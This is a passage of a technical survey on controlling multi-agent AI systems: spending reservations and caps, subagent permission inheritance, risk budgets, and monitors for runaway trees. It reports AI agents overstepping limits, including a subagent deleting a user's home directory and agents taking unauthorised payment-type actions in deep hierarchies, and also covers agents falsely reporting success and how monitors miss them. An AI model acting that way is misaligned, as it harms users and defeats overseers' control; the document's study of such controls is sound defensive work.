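When a call doesn't fit the remaining budget, the harness can sometimes shrink it instead of refusing it. *MeterRouter* (2026), a method for choosing models within a budget, converts the remaining money into a limit on output tokens. Suppose 10 cents remain, input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15 per million. A prompt of 20,000 tokens costs 6 cents, and the other 4 cents pay for about 2,700 tokens of output. If another agent still has to process the answer, *MeterRouter* holds back the minimum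 cost of that step. Holding back 1 cent would reduce the limit to 2,000 tokens.

*Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, similarly caps each response at the number of tokens left. This can cut an answer off partway, and the partial answer still costs money but may be useless. *MeterRouter* reduces this risk by excluding any model that is too expensive to produce an answer of a minimum length with the remaining money.

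### When the reply never arrives

Settlement requires the actual cost, which may be unavailable if the connection drops or the harness crashes while waiting for a call to finish. Returning the reservation after a timeout can let the tree of agents spend the same money twice.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a coordinator has permission for two paid actions and assigns one each to workers A and B. B completes its action. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes A has failed and takes back A's share. B then uses that share for another action. A's original payment later goes through, so the workers have completed three actions with permission for two.

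A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because when it expires, a request that never started still looks the same as one that succeeded but whose reply is late. Model calls have the same problem, since a provider may finish and bill for a response that the harness never receives.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), an agent runtime modelled on an operating system, saves each reservation to durable storage before making the call, so a crash can't erase it. It releases the reservation only if it can establish that the call never started. If the call may have started and no better measurement exists, the runtime charges the full reserved amount.

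Zhu and Wang keep such amounts in a separate quarantine, so that the whole budget always adds up:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued.

The system counts a quarantined amount as spent once it has a verified receipt. It makes the money available again if it has proof that the action didn't happen and no longer can. Without either, it keeps the amount in quarantine or writes it off. Zhu and Wang tested the design with a model checker, which searches a simplified version of the design for sequences of events that break the rules. They also crashed two cooperating processes at awkward moments, but did not test the design with live models.

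Charging the maximum when a reply is lost is safe but wasteful. If a call usually costs 10 cents and reserves 50, ten lost replies remove $5 from the budget for about $1 of work. On an unreliable connection, a tree of agents could run out of budget after doing little work. Checking the provider's billing records later would recover most of the difference.

Retries can make a reservation too small. Agent libOS makes one reservation for each logical model call and counts any retries as part of that call, and Zhang warns that its counters therefore don't match what the provider bills. If a provider charges for three attempts, the cost could exceed a reservation sized for one. A harness that limits spending in dollars should reserve enough for every attempt it allows.

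### One pool or separate allowances

Subagents can draw on a shared pool of money or receive separate allowances. With allowances, the total stays within the budget if every parent follows one rule, which Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, state exactly. If a parent holds *H*, spends *c* itself and gives its children *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, then

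*c* + *b*₁ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *H*.

Working up from the bottom of the tree shows why this is enough. An agent with no children spends at most what it holds. Its parent's branch therefore spends at most the parent's own spending plus the children's allowances, a total that the rule keeps within *H*. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the root, whatever the shape of the tree.

The parent's own use of steps and calls is easy to forget. In an illustration by Talluri and colleagues, a parent agent has 30 steps and 100 calls, and its three children receive 15, 5 and 10 steps and 50, 15 and 35 calls. Those allowances add up to the parent's entire budget, so the rule holds only if the parent does nothing itself. It would have no calls left to combine the children's results.

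Talluri and colleagues check the whole tree before the first model call. This check takes negligible time but requires knowing the tree's shape in advance. When a model decides on launches as it works, the harness has to apply the rule at each launch by comparing the new child's allowance with the budget the parent has neither spent nor given away.

The budget calculation must also guard against bad input. *Concordat* deducts each child's allowance from its parent's, but version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10 that gave a child minus $5 would end up with $15. The next version fixed this. *Concordat* also requires a child's budget to be limited wherever its parent's is.

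In *Agent Contracts*, a framework for limiting what agents consume, Ye and Tan (2026) offer three ways to choose the allowances. A parent can divide the money equally, divide it according to each task's estimated difficulty, or let the children request amounts. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises. If every parent holds back 15%, the agents three levels below the root share 61% of the original budget, and those five levels below share 44%.

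Fixed allowances can also leave money with agents that don't need it. In *Agent Contracts*, an agent that finishes returns its unused budget to a common pool, and other agents can receive more from that pool.

Agent libOS instead counts each charge against the agent that incurs it and every agent above it, much as Linux counts a new process against every enclosing group. An operator can therefore give children limits that add up to more than the parent's, and the parent's limit still holds. Agent libOS also requires an agent started from a saved copy to reserve its budget from its current parent, so copying an agent doesn't increase the total budget.

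Suppose a parent has $10 for four children. Three need $1 each and the fourth needs $5, but the parent doesn't know this in advance. In the last column of the table, one of the $1 children gets stuck in a loop and spends as much as it can before the others finish.

| Arrangement | Normal run | One cheap child loops |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | All finish for $8 | The loop can use the entire $10 |
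| Fixed allowances of $2.50 | The fourth stops unfinished, and $4.50 goes unused | The loop stops at $2.50, but the fourth still can't finish |
| Allowances of $2.50, with unused money returned | The fourth finishes after the others return $4.50 | The loop stops at $2.50, and the fourth finishes |
| Shared pool, with a $5 limit per child | All finish for $8 | The loop stops at $5, leaving the fourth $2 short |

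Returned allowances work best in this example, but the fourth child has to pause at $2.50 until its siblings finish. A person or program also has to decide which child gets the returned money. If the harness gives more to any child that asks, the looping child can get more too. An operator who wants parallel agents to run without pausing may prefer the last arrangement, with a lower limit per child.

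A shared pool can also be divided very unevenly. When Khan connected the reservation system to Rig, an existing agent framework written in Rust, four subagents shared a cap of 5 cents. They spent 4 cents in total, so the cap held, but they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls because the money went to whichever subagent requested it first.

Agents on several machines may not be able to use a pool at all. If the connection between two machines breaks while each has a copy of the same balance, agents on both can spend the same last dollar. When the machines reconnect, both copies read zero, so the balances don't reveal the overspending. Zhu and Wang prove that agents can keep spending safely while disconnected only if each side already has its own share. A tree that runs inside one harness doesn't have this problem, so a pool is usually simpler there.

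### The price of a safe estimate

Khan's simple estimator counts each byte of the prompt as a token and doubles the result for Anthropic's models. A token usually covers several bytes, which is why the reservations were four to six times the actual cost. The average across 5,190 calls was 6.2 times, but the median was only 2.5, so a minority of calls had very large reservations.

For a single agent, reserving more than a call costs matters mainly near the end of the budget, because settlement returns the excess after every call. If each call costs 10 cents but the harness reserves 50, it starts refusing calls once less than 50 cents remains. On a $10 budget, that means less than 5% of the budget goes unspent. In Khan's test of a single agent on Rig, the harness completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest after spending 4.04 cents of a 5-cent cap.

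Over-reserving hurts parallel agents more. If each call reserves 50 cents but costs 10, a shared pool of $10 allows only 20 calls at once, although it could pay for 100. Separate allowances are worse. If 20 children receive 50 cents each, each can make one call, and the 40 cents left is too little to reserve another. The tree stops after spending $2 of its $10.

Better estimates reduce the waste. Khan's adaptive estimator, which adjusts to earlier calls, produced a median estimate of 2.1 times the actual cost and added no delay. Exact token counting lowered that figure to between 1.0 and 1.1 but added about a second per call. That result may not hold for every workload, because nobody can count the output tokens before the model writes them. For example, if the prompt costs 1 cent and the output limit allows for another cent, but the model uses only a tenth of that limit, the reservation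 is still 1.8 times the actual cost.

Estimates that are too low are more dangerous, because they let spending exceed the cap. For Anthropic's models, the simple byte count was sometimes too low, by a factor of up to 1.88 when a request included complicated tool descriptions. Doubling the count narrowly covered that case. A cruder estimator in one of Khan's Python tests reserved too little, and spending reached 168% of the cap on one model and 153% on another.

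The cost of running a reasoning model is the hardest to estimate because, according to Khan, its hidden tokens can outnumber the visible ones by 5 to 50 times. Some providers let the customer limit these tokens separately. A limit of 1,024 tokens at $15 per million would add about 1.5 cents to each reservation. Without such a limit, the harness has no reliable maximum to reserve. Providers' rules differ and change, so an operator should check which tokens an output limit includes.

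Settlement can break the cap too, because it relies on the provider's usage report. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that reported only half the true usage. Two-thirds went over the cap, and the average overshoot across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported a fifth of the true usage, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the total with accurate billing data after every three calls cut that average to 23%. A harness could also keep every reservation at its maximum, which protects the cap from false usage reports but wastes the unused part permanently instead of temporarily.

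### Caps that act after the money is spent

Many agent frameworks limit steps or turns instead of spending, and operators sometimes rely on those limits to control cost. Khan tested three such frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, on a task that made the agent retry repeatedly. Khan also tested LiteLLM, a proxy that forwards model calls and checks the cost of each one after it returns. With Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of 2 cents, all four exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's reservation system never did.

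A second test used a cap of about half a cent, three cheaper models and ten runs for each combination. The table gives average spending as a share of the cap.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No completed runs |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LiteLLM budget | 105% | 168% | 113% |
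| Khan's reservation system | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The same four-turn limit in AutoGen allowed 28 times as much spending with Claude Haiku 4.5 as with GPT-4o mini. A turn limit can stop a loop, but it doesn't cap spending at a fixed dollar amount. LiteLLM controlled spending much better because it tracked money and acted only one call late.

The 0% in the last row makes the harness look better than it was, because the harness refused the first call. With GPT-4o mini, it stopped the agent with 88% of the money unspent. At such a small cap, reserving too much prevented most of the work, while LiteLLM exceeded the cap by only 5% with the same model.

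*Agent Contracts* also normally checks usage between actions. In 50 trials with three agents each, the allowances never added up to more than the total budget. But one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. When Khan tested the framework with a check before each call, usage stayed within the cap.

Ye and Tan also report a 90% reduction in tokens on 70 programming problems, but the token budget can't have caused it. The limited agents had a budget of 50,000 tokens and used 3,461 on average. Given the reported variance, no run can have used more than about 30,000. The reduction must have come from other differences, such as a limit of three rounds instead of six and prompts that told the agents how much budget they had left. The limited agents also solved 53% of the problems, compared with 60% for the other agents, a difference that could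 be due to chance.

The dollar cap in Anthropic's toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK, also takes effect late, and spending can far exceed a small cap. In *When the docs fall short*, a developer set a limit of 1 cent in Claude Code and asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees. The run ended with a budget error after spending about 8 cents. The cap couldn't stop the spending in time because the whole task took one turn.

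Anthropic gives a more precise bound for its hosted agents, which can exceed a session's cap by at most one model request per thread. If 20 threads are each making a request that costs 20 cents, the session can end almost $4 above its cap. That nearly doubles the spending on a $5 budget but hardly matters on a $500 one. An operator with a strict limit can set the cap $4 lower, which in effect permanently reserves the cost of one request for every thread, including idle ones.

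Some libraries check even less often. *budget.rs*, part of a Rust library for coordinating agents, checks the reported total before starting each agent, so the total can exceed the limit by as much as one agent spends. If the library starts several agents at once, the excess could presumably be as much as the whole batch spends.

A spending cap that acts one response late is still useful. Ye and Tan describe two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000, or about $3 a minute. A $500 cap of this kind would have stopped them within about three hours, with negligible overshoot.

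A budget's effect also depends on when its count resets. In the Claude Agent SDK, clearing the conversation starts the budget over, and when a session is resumed, earlier spending doesn't count towards the new call's budget. A program that resumes a session ten times with a $5 cap could therefore spend $50. Docker keeps its counters in memory, so restarting its server resets them even if the conversation and its recorded cost survive. Docker's budget also doesn't cover agents that run in an external harness.

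Operators who build their own limit on top of the Claude Agent SDK need a counter that includes subagents. According to Anthropic, the `usage` figure for each turn leaves them out when an application sends several turns in one call. The `total_cost_usd` figure includes them, but it is an estimate.

Codex gained a token budget in June 2026. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, defined its settings in a change to the Codex source code. The budget covers every agent thread in a run and counts weighted tokens, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of dollars. In the example settings, the limit is 100,000, each token the model writes counts as 1 and each token it reads counts as 0.1. A call that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 therefore uses 12,000 of the limit. Both weights default to 1, and at that setting the same call would use up the whole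 budget.

The check happens after the tokens have been used. In *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, the same developer explains that all threads record their usage in one ledger. The update that exhausts the budget, and every later update, aborts the turn of the thread that made it. If another thread is waiting for a response then, it stops only after recording the tokens used by that response.

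*Rollout Token Budgets* (2026), an article about the feature, describes it as a hard boundary that doesn't kill threads in the middle of an operation, but letting those operations finish allows the overshoot. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) adds that Codex's `token_budget` is a separate feature, so an operator who wants to cap a whole tree has to enable `rollout_budget`. With that setting, launching more subagents doesn't raise the limit, but each thread still running when the ledger runs out can add one more response's tokens to the total.

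## Separating permission to launch from permission to act

A spending limit does little to prevent harm, because a destructive action can cost almost nothing. In July 2026, a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent ran a delete command that destroyed most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorised. The French trade press article *OpenAI reconnaît que GPT-5.6 peut supprimer accidentellement des fichiers* describes similar reports from other Codex users.

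The damage took only one launch and one command, so a tighter cap on depth, concurrency or cost would not have prevented it. Confining the subagent to the project directory would have protected the files outside it, however many other subagents were running.

Launch limits also restrict harmless work. A subagent without network access that reads a copy of the code uses compute, but it can't delete the original or send the code anywhere. An operator who worries about harm rather than cost should therefore limit authority, which is permission to take actions with effects outside a sandbox.

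### What subagents inherit

Two settings control a Codex agent's authority. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the sandbox determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when it must ask a person. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off and the operating system typically confines the agent to the current workspace.

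Codex subagents inherit the parent's sandbox, according to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026. An operator can define a custom agent as read-only, but Codex reapplies any permission changes the user made during the session, even if the agent's file is stricter. A read-only reviewer could therefore gain write access if the user had loosened the settings for another task.

Claude Code has a similar risk. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, if the main session skips permission prompts, every subagent does too, even if its definition sets a stricter mode. Anthropic warns that this gives subagents full access to the system, even though their instructions may be less restrictive than the main agent's.

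By default, a Claude Code subagent also gets every tool available to subagents. Listing fewer tools in its definition is a more reliable restriction than setting its mode, because an unlisted tool isn't in the subagent's session at all. The available restrictions have different gaps, though:

| Restriction | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A `tools` list in the subagent's definition | Removes unlisted tools | If the list includes Bash, the subagent may still write files through shell commands |
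| `allowed_tools` in the Agent SDK | Approves the listed tools in advance | Unlisted tools stay available |
| A rule denying edits to a folder | Blocks Claude's file tools and common shell writes, in every mode | A script that Claude runs can still open and change the files |
| A separate working copy of the repository | Keeps the subagent's edits apart from the main copy | The checks cover the repository, not the network |

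If a user gives a background subagent an approval that lasts for the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main agent. A subagent can also have more authority than its parent, because an operator can connect the subagent to an outside service that the parent can't use.

A subagent's actual permissions are worth testing, for example by having it attempt a harmless action that its settings should forbid. The security company PromptArmor found that subagents in Claude Code's workflows inherited the session's approval mode, although Anthropic had documented that they always ran in a restricted mode (PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs*).

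### Narrowing authority at each launch

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes that a subagent should never have more authority than its parent. Each agent has a scope, which lists the resources it may use, the kinds of action it may take, the classes of data it may see and the combinations of actions it may not perform. A gateway outside the model gives the child only what both the parent's scope and the child's role allow, and applies the prohibitions of both. For example, if the parent may read and edit code, and the child's role is to read code and send email, the child may only read code.

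Muruaga also scores each resource from 0 to 1 by the damage its misuse could do. An agent can use a resource only if the score is no higher than the agent's ceiling minus the amount already used by the chain of agents above it. A child agent inherits that used amount, so a launch doesn't reset the count.

Suppose a root agent has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.14 by changing a calendar entry. Each launch lowers the ceiling by 30%, Muruaga's default, and every resource is within scope.

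| Agent | Ceiling | Remaining | Resources within reach |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Root | 1.00 | 0.86 | Calendar entry (0.14), team document (0.40), customer record (0.72), external email (0.78) |
| Child | 0.70 | 0.56 | Calendar entry, team document |
| Grandchild | 0.49 | 0.35 | Calendar entry |

Muruaga's first theorem is that the set of reachable resources can't grow from parent to child, because neither the scope nor the remaining amount can grow. The theorem limits each child relative to its parent but doesn't limit the siblings' combined effect, so ten children could each damage a team document.

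In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider agents that create modified successors. If an agent with permission to spend 100 units creates two successors and each receives a copy of that permission, together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang solve this by dividing the amount between the successors. Some permissions can't be divided, and the system can assign those to at most one successor.

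Sibling agents can also cause harm by combining different permissions. If one can read confidential files and another can send external email, together they can leak the files. Muruaga's gateway keeps a history of the whole session and refuses an action that would complete a prohibited combination. It has to check actions one at a time, for the same reason that a shared budget needs a lock.

Muruaga tested the gateway by inserting an attacker's tool call after an agent's first legitimate one. Without the gateway, 75% to 100% of attempts to leak data succeeded, depending on the test, and with it none did. But on another benchmark, removing a single prohibited pair let 39.9% of data thefts through. The gateway also failed to stop 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action.

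The protection lowered the agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving some actions, and by 13.9 points when the test denied those actions.

Agents can also exceed their authority without an attacker. Xu and colleagues gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved some actions. For example, agents could prepare a batch of payments but not issue them. As the hierarchy deepened from one level to three, the share of tasks with an unauthorised action rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, while the completion rate rose by only 4.6 percentage points. The deeper trees also had more agents and handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause.

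The researchers tried two remedies. In one, each agent passed a policy to its subagents and could narrow it but not widen it. This stopped every unauthorised action but also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required, because parent agents couldn't foresee what their subagents would need.

In the other, a separate component derived a policy from the user's original request and checked every call against it. The checks blocked at most 3.5% of required calls, but some unauthorised actions still got through. The main test automatically approved every request for confirmation, so a person might have stopped more of these actions.

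Muruaga's gateway computes the narrowing from predefined roles, so the first remedy's failure isn't direct evidence against it. The result still supports keeping a copy of the user's limits outside the agent tree, where a parent agent's poor summary can't change them.

Using cheaper models for subagents may make the problem worse. In the hierarchies, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took unauthorised actions in 1.0% of tasks on average, and teams of GPT-5.4 Nano agents did so in 9.4%. When Sol led and Nano did the work, the rate was 24.9%. Sol often left out the user's restrictions when it delegated. Sol subagents seldom took unauthorised actions as a result, but Nano subagents did.

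### Charging for risk when an agent acts

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, separates launching from acting altogether. Every subagent starts in a sandbox and can launch others there, without any authority to act outside it. (This is Molly Wang, not Zhu's co-author.)

An agent counts as sandboxed if outside controls make it impossible for the agent to cause a specified harm, so whether an agent is sandboxed depends on the harm in question. Letting an agent read customer records in a sealed environment is harmless if the concern is deletion, but not if the agent shouldn't see the records at all.

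Wang's system then works as follows:

1. The operator defines the harm and sets a risk budget δ, the highest acceptable probability that the whole tree causes it.
2. Subagents explore in the sandbox without using any of the risk budget.
3. When one requests an action that could cause the harm, such as deploying code, a program called the governor checks it against fixed rules and sets a charge, which must be at least the probability that the action causes the harm.
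4. If the charge fits in the remaining budget, the governor deducts it and allows that one action. Otherwise it refuses, or asks for a narrower request.

With a budget of 5% and a charge of 1% per action, the tree can take five such actions. A retry needs a new charge, and a person's approval doesn't exempt a request from the process. If the governor grants a permission for an hour, the charge has to cover everything the agent could do with it in that hour.

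Money reserved for a call is returned if the call doesn't use it, but the governor doesn't restore the risk budget an action used, even if the action turns out to be harmless. If an agent got its 1% back after every harmless deployment, it could deploy 100 times, and the chance of at least one harmful deployment would be about 63% if the risks were independent.

When every action uses the same amount of the risk budget, the budget is a cap on the number of authorised actions. An operator without good risk estimates could still use it as a cap, for example by allowing one deployment per request. The cap would hold, but nobody would know what probability of harm it corresponded to.

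### Why the total stays within the budget

Let *H*ᵢ be the event that authorised action *i* causes the harm, and let *a*ᵢ be its charge. Wang assumes that

P(*H*ᵢ | everything known before action *i*) ≤ *a*ᵢ

and that *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … ≤ δ in every run. The proof that the total probability of harm is at most δ has four steps:

1. The probability that at least one of the first *n* actions causes harm is at most P(*H*₁) + … + P(*H*ₙ). This is true of any events, because the sum counts overlaps more than once.
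2. P(*H*ᵢ) is the average, over all possible histories, of the probability given each history. In each history that probability is at most the charge, so P(*H*ᵢ) is at most the average charge for action *i*.
3. The sum in step 1 is therefore at most the average of *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ. That total never exceeds δ in any history, so its average can't either.
4. The argument works for every *n*, so it also covers a tree with no limit on the number of actions.

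The proof doesn't require the branches to be independent. Suppose five actions each have a 1% chance of causing harm. The chance that at least one does is 4.9% if they fail independently, 1% if they all depend on the same hidden bug and always fail together, and 5% if no two can fail in the same run. All three are within a 5% budget.

The bound applies to one request, so an operator who ran 1,000 requests with a 5% budget could expect up to 50 to cause harm. The budget for a serious harm would have to be far smaller, and such small risks are difficult to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1% takes about 300 independent trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Wang's theorem assumes valid charges and doesn't provide a way to obtain them.

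### When the average risk is too low

An estimate can be correct on average and still be too low for the branches that receive authority. Suppose half of all branches have no chance of causing harm and the other half have a 2% chance. A monitor that reports a 1% risk for every branch is correct on average. But if the parent requests authority only for the difficult cases, and those are the risky half, every chosen branch has a 2% risk.

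In Wang's general version, an average risk of *r* becomes 2*r* among the chosen branches. With a budget of 5%, the governor would allow five actions rated at 1% each, although their true risks added up to 10%. In a deeper tree, a second round of selection could raise the risk to 4*r* if the risky half again consisted of harmless branches and branches twice as risky.

Selection can also lower the risk. A parent that seeks authority only for patches that pass their tests may choose safer branches than average, and a charge based on the average would then cause false refusals. In both cases, the estimate has to come from trials on branches selected in the same way. Operators should check the estimates again whenever they change how parents choose branches or which model makes the choice.

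### Charging at launch or at action

A simpler system could charge the risk budget whenever a subagent launches. Wang shows that this is never better than charging when a subagent acts, if everything else, including the charges and the sandbox, stays the same. Only some launched subagents go on to act, so charging only for those can't use more of the budget.

Wang also simulated 200,000 cases, using half to choose the number of candidates and half to measure the results. In each case, a parent generated several candidate solutions, saw an imperfect score for each and acted on the highest-scoring one. The risk budget was 5% and each charge was 1%. Utility was the chosen candidate's true quality, from 0 to 1, minus 0.004 per candidate for compute.

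| When the charge applies | Candidates | Average utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| At launch | 5 | 0.697 |
| At action | 14 | 0.737 |

The gain of 0.040, or about 6%, comes from having more candidates to choose from, and it depends on cheap compute. If each candidate cost a little over twice as much, 14 candidates would be no better than 5, though some number in between might be better than either.

The launch rule in this comparison is also unusually strict, because it keeps the charge for a candidate even after the parent discards it. If the system returned that charge, the parent could generate candidates in batches, keep the best so far and eventually compare all 14. Charging at action would then mainly save time. The simulation used random numbers in place of agents, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how large the benefit would be in a real product.

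### How authority spreads through a tree

Wang also applies the arithmetic for launches to authorised agents, counting only the children that receive authority. If an authorised agent generates *m* candidates on average and each receives authority with probability *s*, it has *ms* authorised children on average. For example, an agent that generates three candidates has an average of only 0.6 authorised children if one candidate in five receives authority.

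In the model, each authorised agent independently causes harm with probability *p*, the local risk. A tree is harmless only if its root causes no harm and every authorised child's subtree is harmless. When the number of authorised children follows a Poisson distribution, the probability *h* of no harm satisfies

*h* = (1 − *p*) e^(*ms*(*h* − 1)).

The overall risk is 1 − *h*, taking the largest solution between 0 and 1:

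| Authorised children per authorised agent | Overall risk when *p* is 0.5% | Overall risk when *p* is 0.001% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | About 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When each agent launches an average of 0.6 authorised agents, the average tree contains 2.5 authorised agents, so the tree's risk of causing harm is about 2.5 times that of a single agent. Making each agent 500 times safer therefore makes the tree almost 500 times safer. If the average rises to 1.4, the same improvement barely matters, because about 51% of trees grow forever and, with endless independent risks, eventually cause harm.

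The last row shows the danger of unlimited authority and is not a forecast, since real trees don't grow forever. With a depth cap of 3 and an average of 1.4 authorised children per agent, there are about 7.1 authorised agents. A local risk of 0.5% then gives an overall risk of at most about 3.6%, which is much lower than 51.86% but still several times the risk of a single agent.

Real agents also share models and tools, so their failures aren't independent. If there is a 1% chance of a shared defect that always causes harm, the overall risk can't fall below 1%, however safe the agents are otherwise. The risk budget still covers this case as long as the charges account for the defect.

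The model can help us choose how readily to grant authority. With a budget of 5% and a charge of 1%, the average total charge stays within budget if authorised agents average at most 0.8 authorised children each. An individual tree can be much larger than average, so the governor still has to enforce the budget in each run.

Wang extends the planning to agents with different roles by subtracting a penalty for risk from the value each agent adds. Suppose the penalty is 5 units of value per 1% of risk, and a first, second and third deployment agent would add 10, 6 and 2 units after compute costs, each at 1% risk. The plan would authorise only the first two, because the third adds less value than its penalty. A smaller risk budget generally means a higher penalty, so the plan drops the least valuable grants first.

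A tree of sandboxed subagents can keep growing without using any of the risk budget, so it needs separate limits on compute and concurrency. The sandbox also has to isolate subagents reliably, because a subagent that can reach a production password or a shared database from inside it may cause harm that the governor never counted against the budget.

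## Watching a running tree and shutting it down

A tree of agents can stay within its limits on launches, money and authority and still waste most of what it spends, for example by repeating a failed search. To detect and stop this, the system needs a monitor that measures the tree while it runs and a way to reach every agent in it.

### Recording which agent launched which

If a request grows into 40 agents that spend $2 each, the tree costs $80 even though no single agent looks expensive. The harness can make the total visible by putting the agent's own identifier, its parent's and the root's on every record. An operator can then add up cost or launches by root identifier for the whole tree, or follow the parent identifiers to get the total for any branch and see where the growth began.

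The harness has to attach these identifiers itself because the provider can't supply them later. A provider's bill groups charges by product and period, and *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) points out that the provider never sees which job a call belonged to. The paper proposes keeping a separate ledger with one row per model call and comparing its total with each invoice. Spending that appears only on the invoice probably came from calls that bypassed the ledger. In a simulation, this comparison estimated the share of spending missing from the ledger to within 0.24 percentage points.

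Claude Code can export records with a session identifier, an agent identifier and a parent identifier, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. The parent field is blank for agents that the main session launched directly, so a program that rebuilds the tree has to treat a blank parent as the root. A session can include many requests, so a sum over the session may mix several trees. Claude Code's traces, a beta feature, separate the trees better because each turn has its own record, and a subagent's calls appear beneath the tool call that launched it.

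These records can still miss an agent that starts through the command line, because Claude Code doesn't pass its export settings to the commands it runs.

*ClawTrace* (2026), a tracing add-on for OpenClaw, prices cached tokens separately because charging them at the full rate would overstate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0. With that error, an alarm set at $10 would go off after only $5 to $6.25 of real spending.

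A monitor also has to detect when data stops arriving. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps working if it can't deliver its records, and by default no error appears. A runaway agent with a broken connection would therefore look idle. An alarm for any running agent that hasn't reported for a few minutes would catch this.

### What each signal catches

| Signal | Catches | Misses |
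|---|---|---|
| Spending rate of the tree | Any fault that uses money quickly | Slow waste, and usage that nobody records |
| Launch rate of the tree | Multiplying agents, often before they have spent much | A loop inside one agent, or servers rented through tool calls |
| Repeated identical calls | An agent stuck on one step | Repeats with small changes |
| Time without progress | Long cycles of exploration and repair | Steady progress on work nobody wanted |
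| A model that reads transcripts | Drift from the task | Mistakes that look like ordinary work |

Spending and launch rates are easy to compute, and earlier runs of the same kind can supply the thresholds.

A stuck agent is easier to define. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of the last 20 calls. This catches a loop within three repetitions. The harness's older safeguards counted repeated use of the same type of tool and took many more steps to react.

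The fingerprint ignores the result, so an agent that keeps checking on a long job looks stuck even if each check returns something new. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as a repeat only if it also returns the same result as before. Even by this definition, a single repeat is weak evidence of a serious fault. On average across six models, 59.5% of runs with a repeat failed, compared with 33.4% without one. For the small model Qwen3-8B, working from a summarised history, 57.3% of runs contained a repeat, so a monitor that stopped runs at the first repeat would end more than half of them. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, waits until the same call has returned the same result four times in a row.

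Blocking repeated calls does little to stop an agent from proposing them. When Chen and colleagues had the harness return the earlier result instead of rerunning the call, Qwen3-8B still proposed calls it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block. A direct instruction may work better. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses, responds to repeated calls by telling the agent to write its summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and a cap on calls ended the other two.

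If the monitor keeps a separate history for each agent, it will miss a chain in which every agent hands the same task to a child, because each child starts with an empty history. Comparing launch prompts across the whole tree would catch the chain.

To measure time without progress, the harness needs a result it can check, such as tests passed or files finished. *DynSTEER* (2026) tested rules for stopping runs early, including one for stagnation. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, the stagnation rule accounted for two-thirds of the stopped runs, but all the rules together saved only 8.4% of steps. In the reported Codex run, the agent extended an interface check to the login system and release process. A progress rule would also miss a run like that if the agent kept finishing tasks.

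A model that reads the transcript could notice that kind of drift. *AgentForesight* (2026) trained one to follow multi-agent runs as they proceed, and the model raised false alarms on 4 of 169 safe runs. In one of those runs, an agent checking algebra recorded that the answer was wrong and corrected itself a step later, after the alarm had gone off. Waiting a few steps before raising an alarm would avoid such false alarms but would also delay the correct ones.

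Models do worse at recognising agents that falsely report success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a test of five models with five prompting strategies, in which no combination had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Reading transcripts also takes a lot of computation. A model that rereads a 100,000-token transcript after each of 50 steps processes 5 million tokens, so it makes sense to read only the latest steps, or only runs flagged by a signal that takes less computation.

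### TokenOps, a worked system

TokenOps, an open-source system that Microsoft described in 2026, combines several of these signals. It treats everything from the first model call to the last, including subagents, as one run with one identifier. Code around the model client records each call in a ledger, along with its run, agent and step. Most tools that limit spending track it by API key or user, so they can't separate two runs that share a key.

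In the first version, a research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes. Each process kept its own total, so the second had no record of what the first had spent. With a cap of $2 on the run, the two could spend $4 while every check passed. The agents worked one after the other, so this wasn't the race that Khan reproduced. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the total into a ledger that both processes share.

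By default, each process still reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared one just after the call, which saves time but can let spending exceed the cap. A stricter setting reads the shared total before every call. In the published sample code, the check and the ledger entry are separate steps, so anyone who runs subagents in parallel should test whether two calls can pass the check at the same time.

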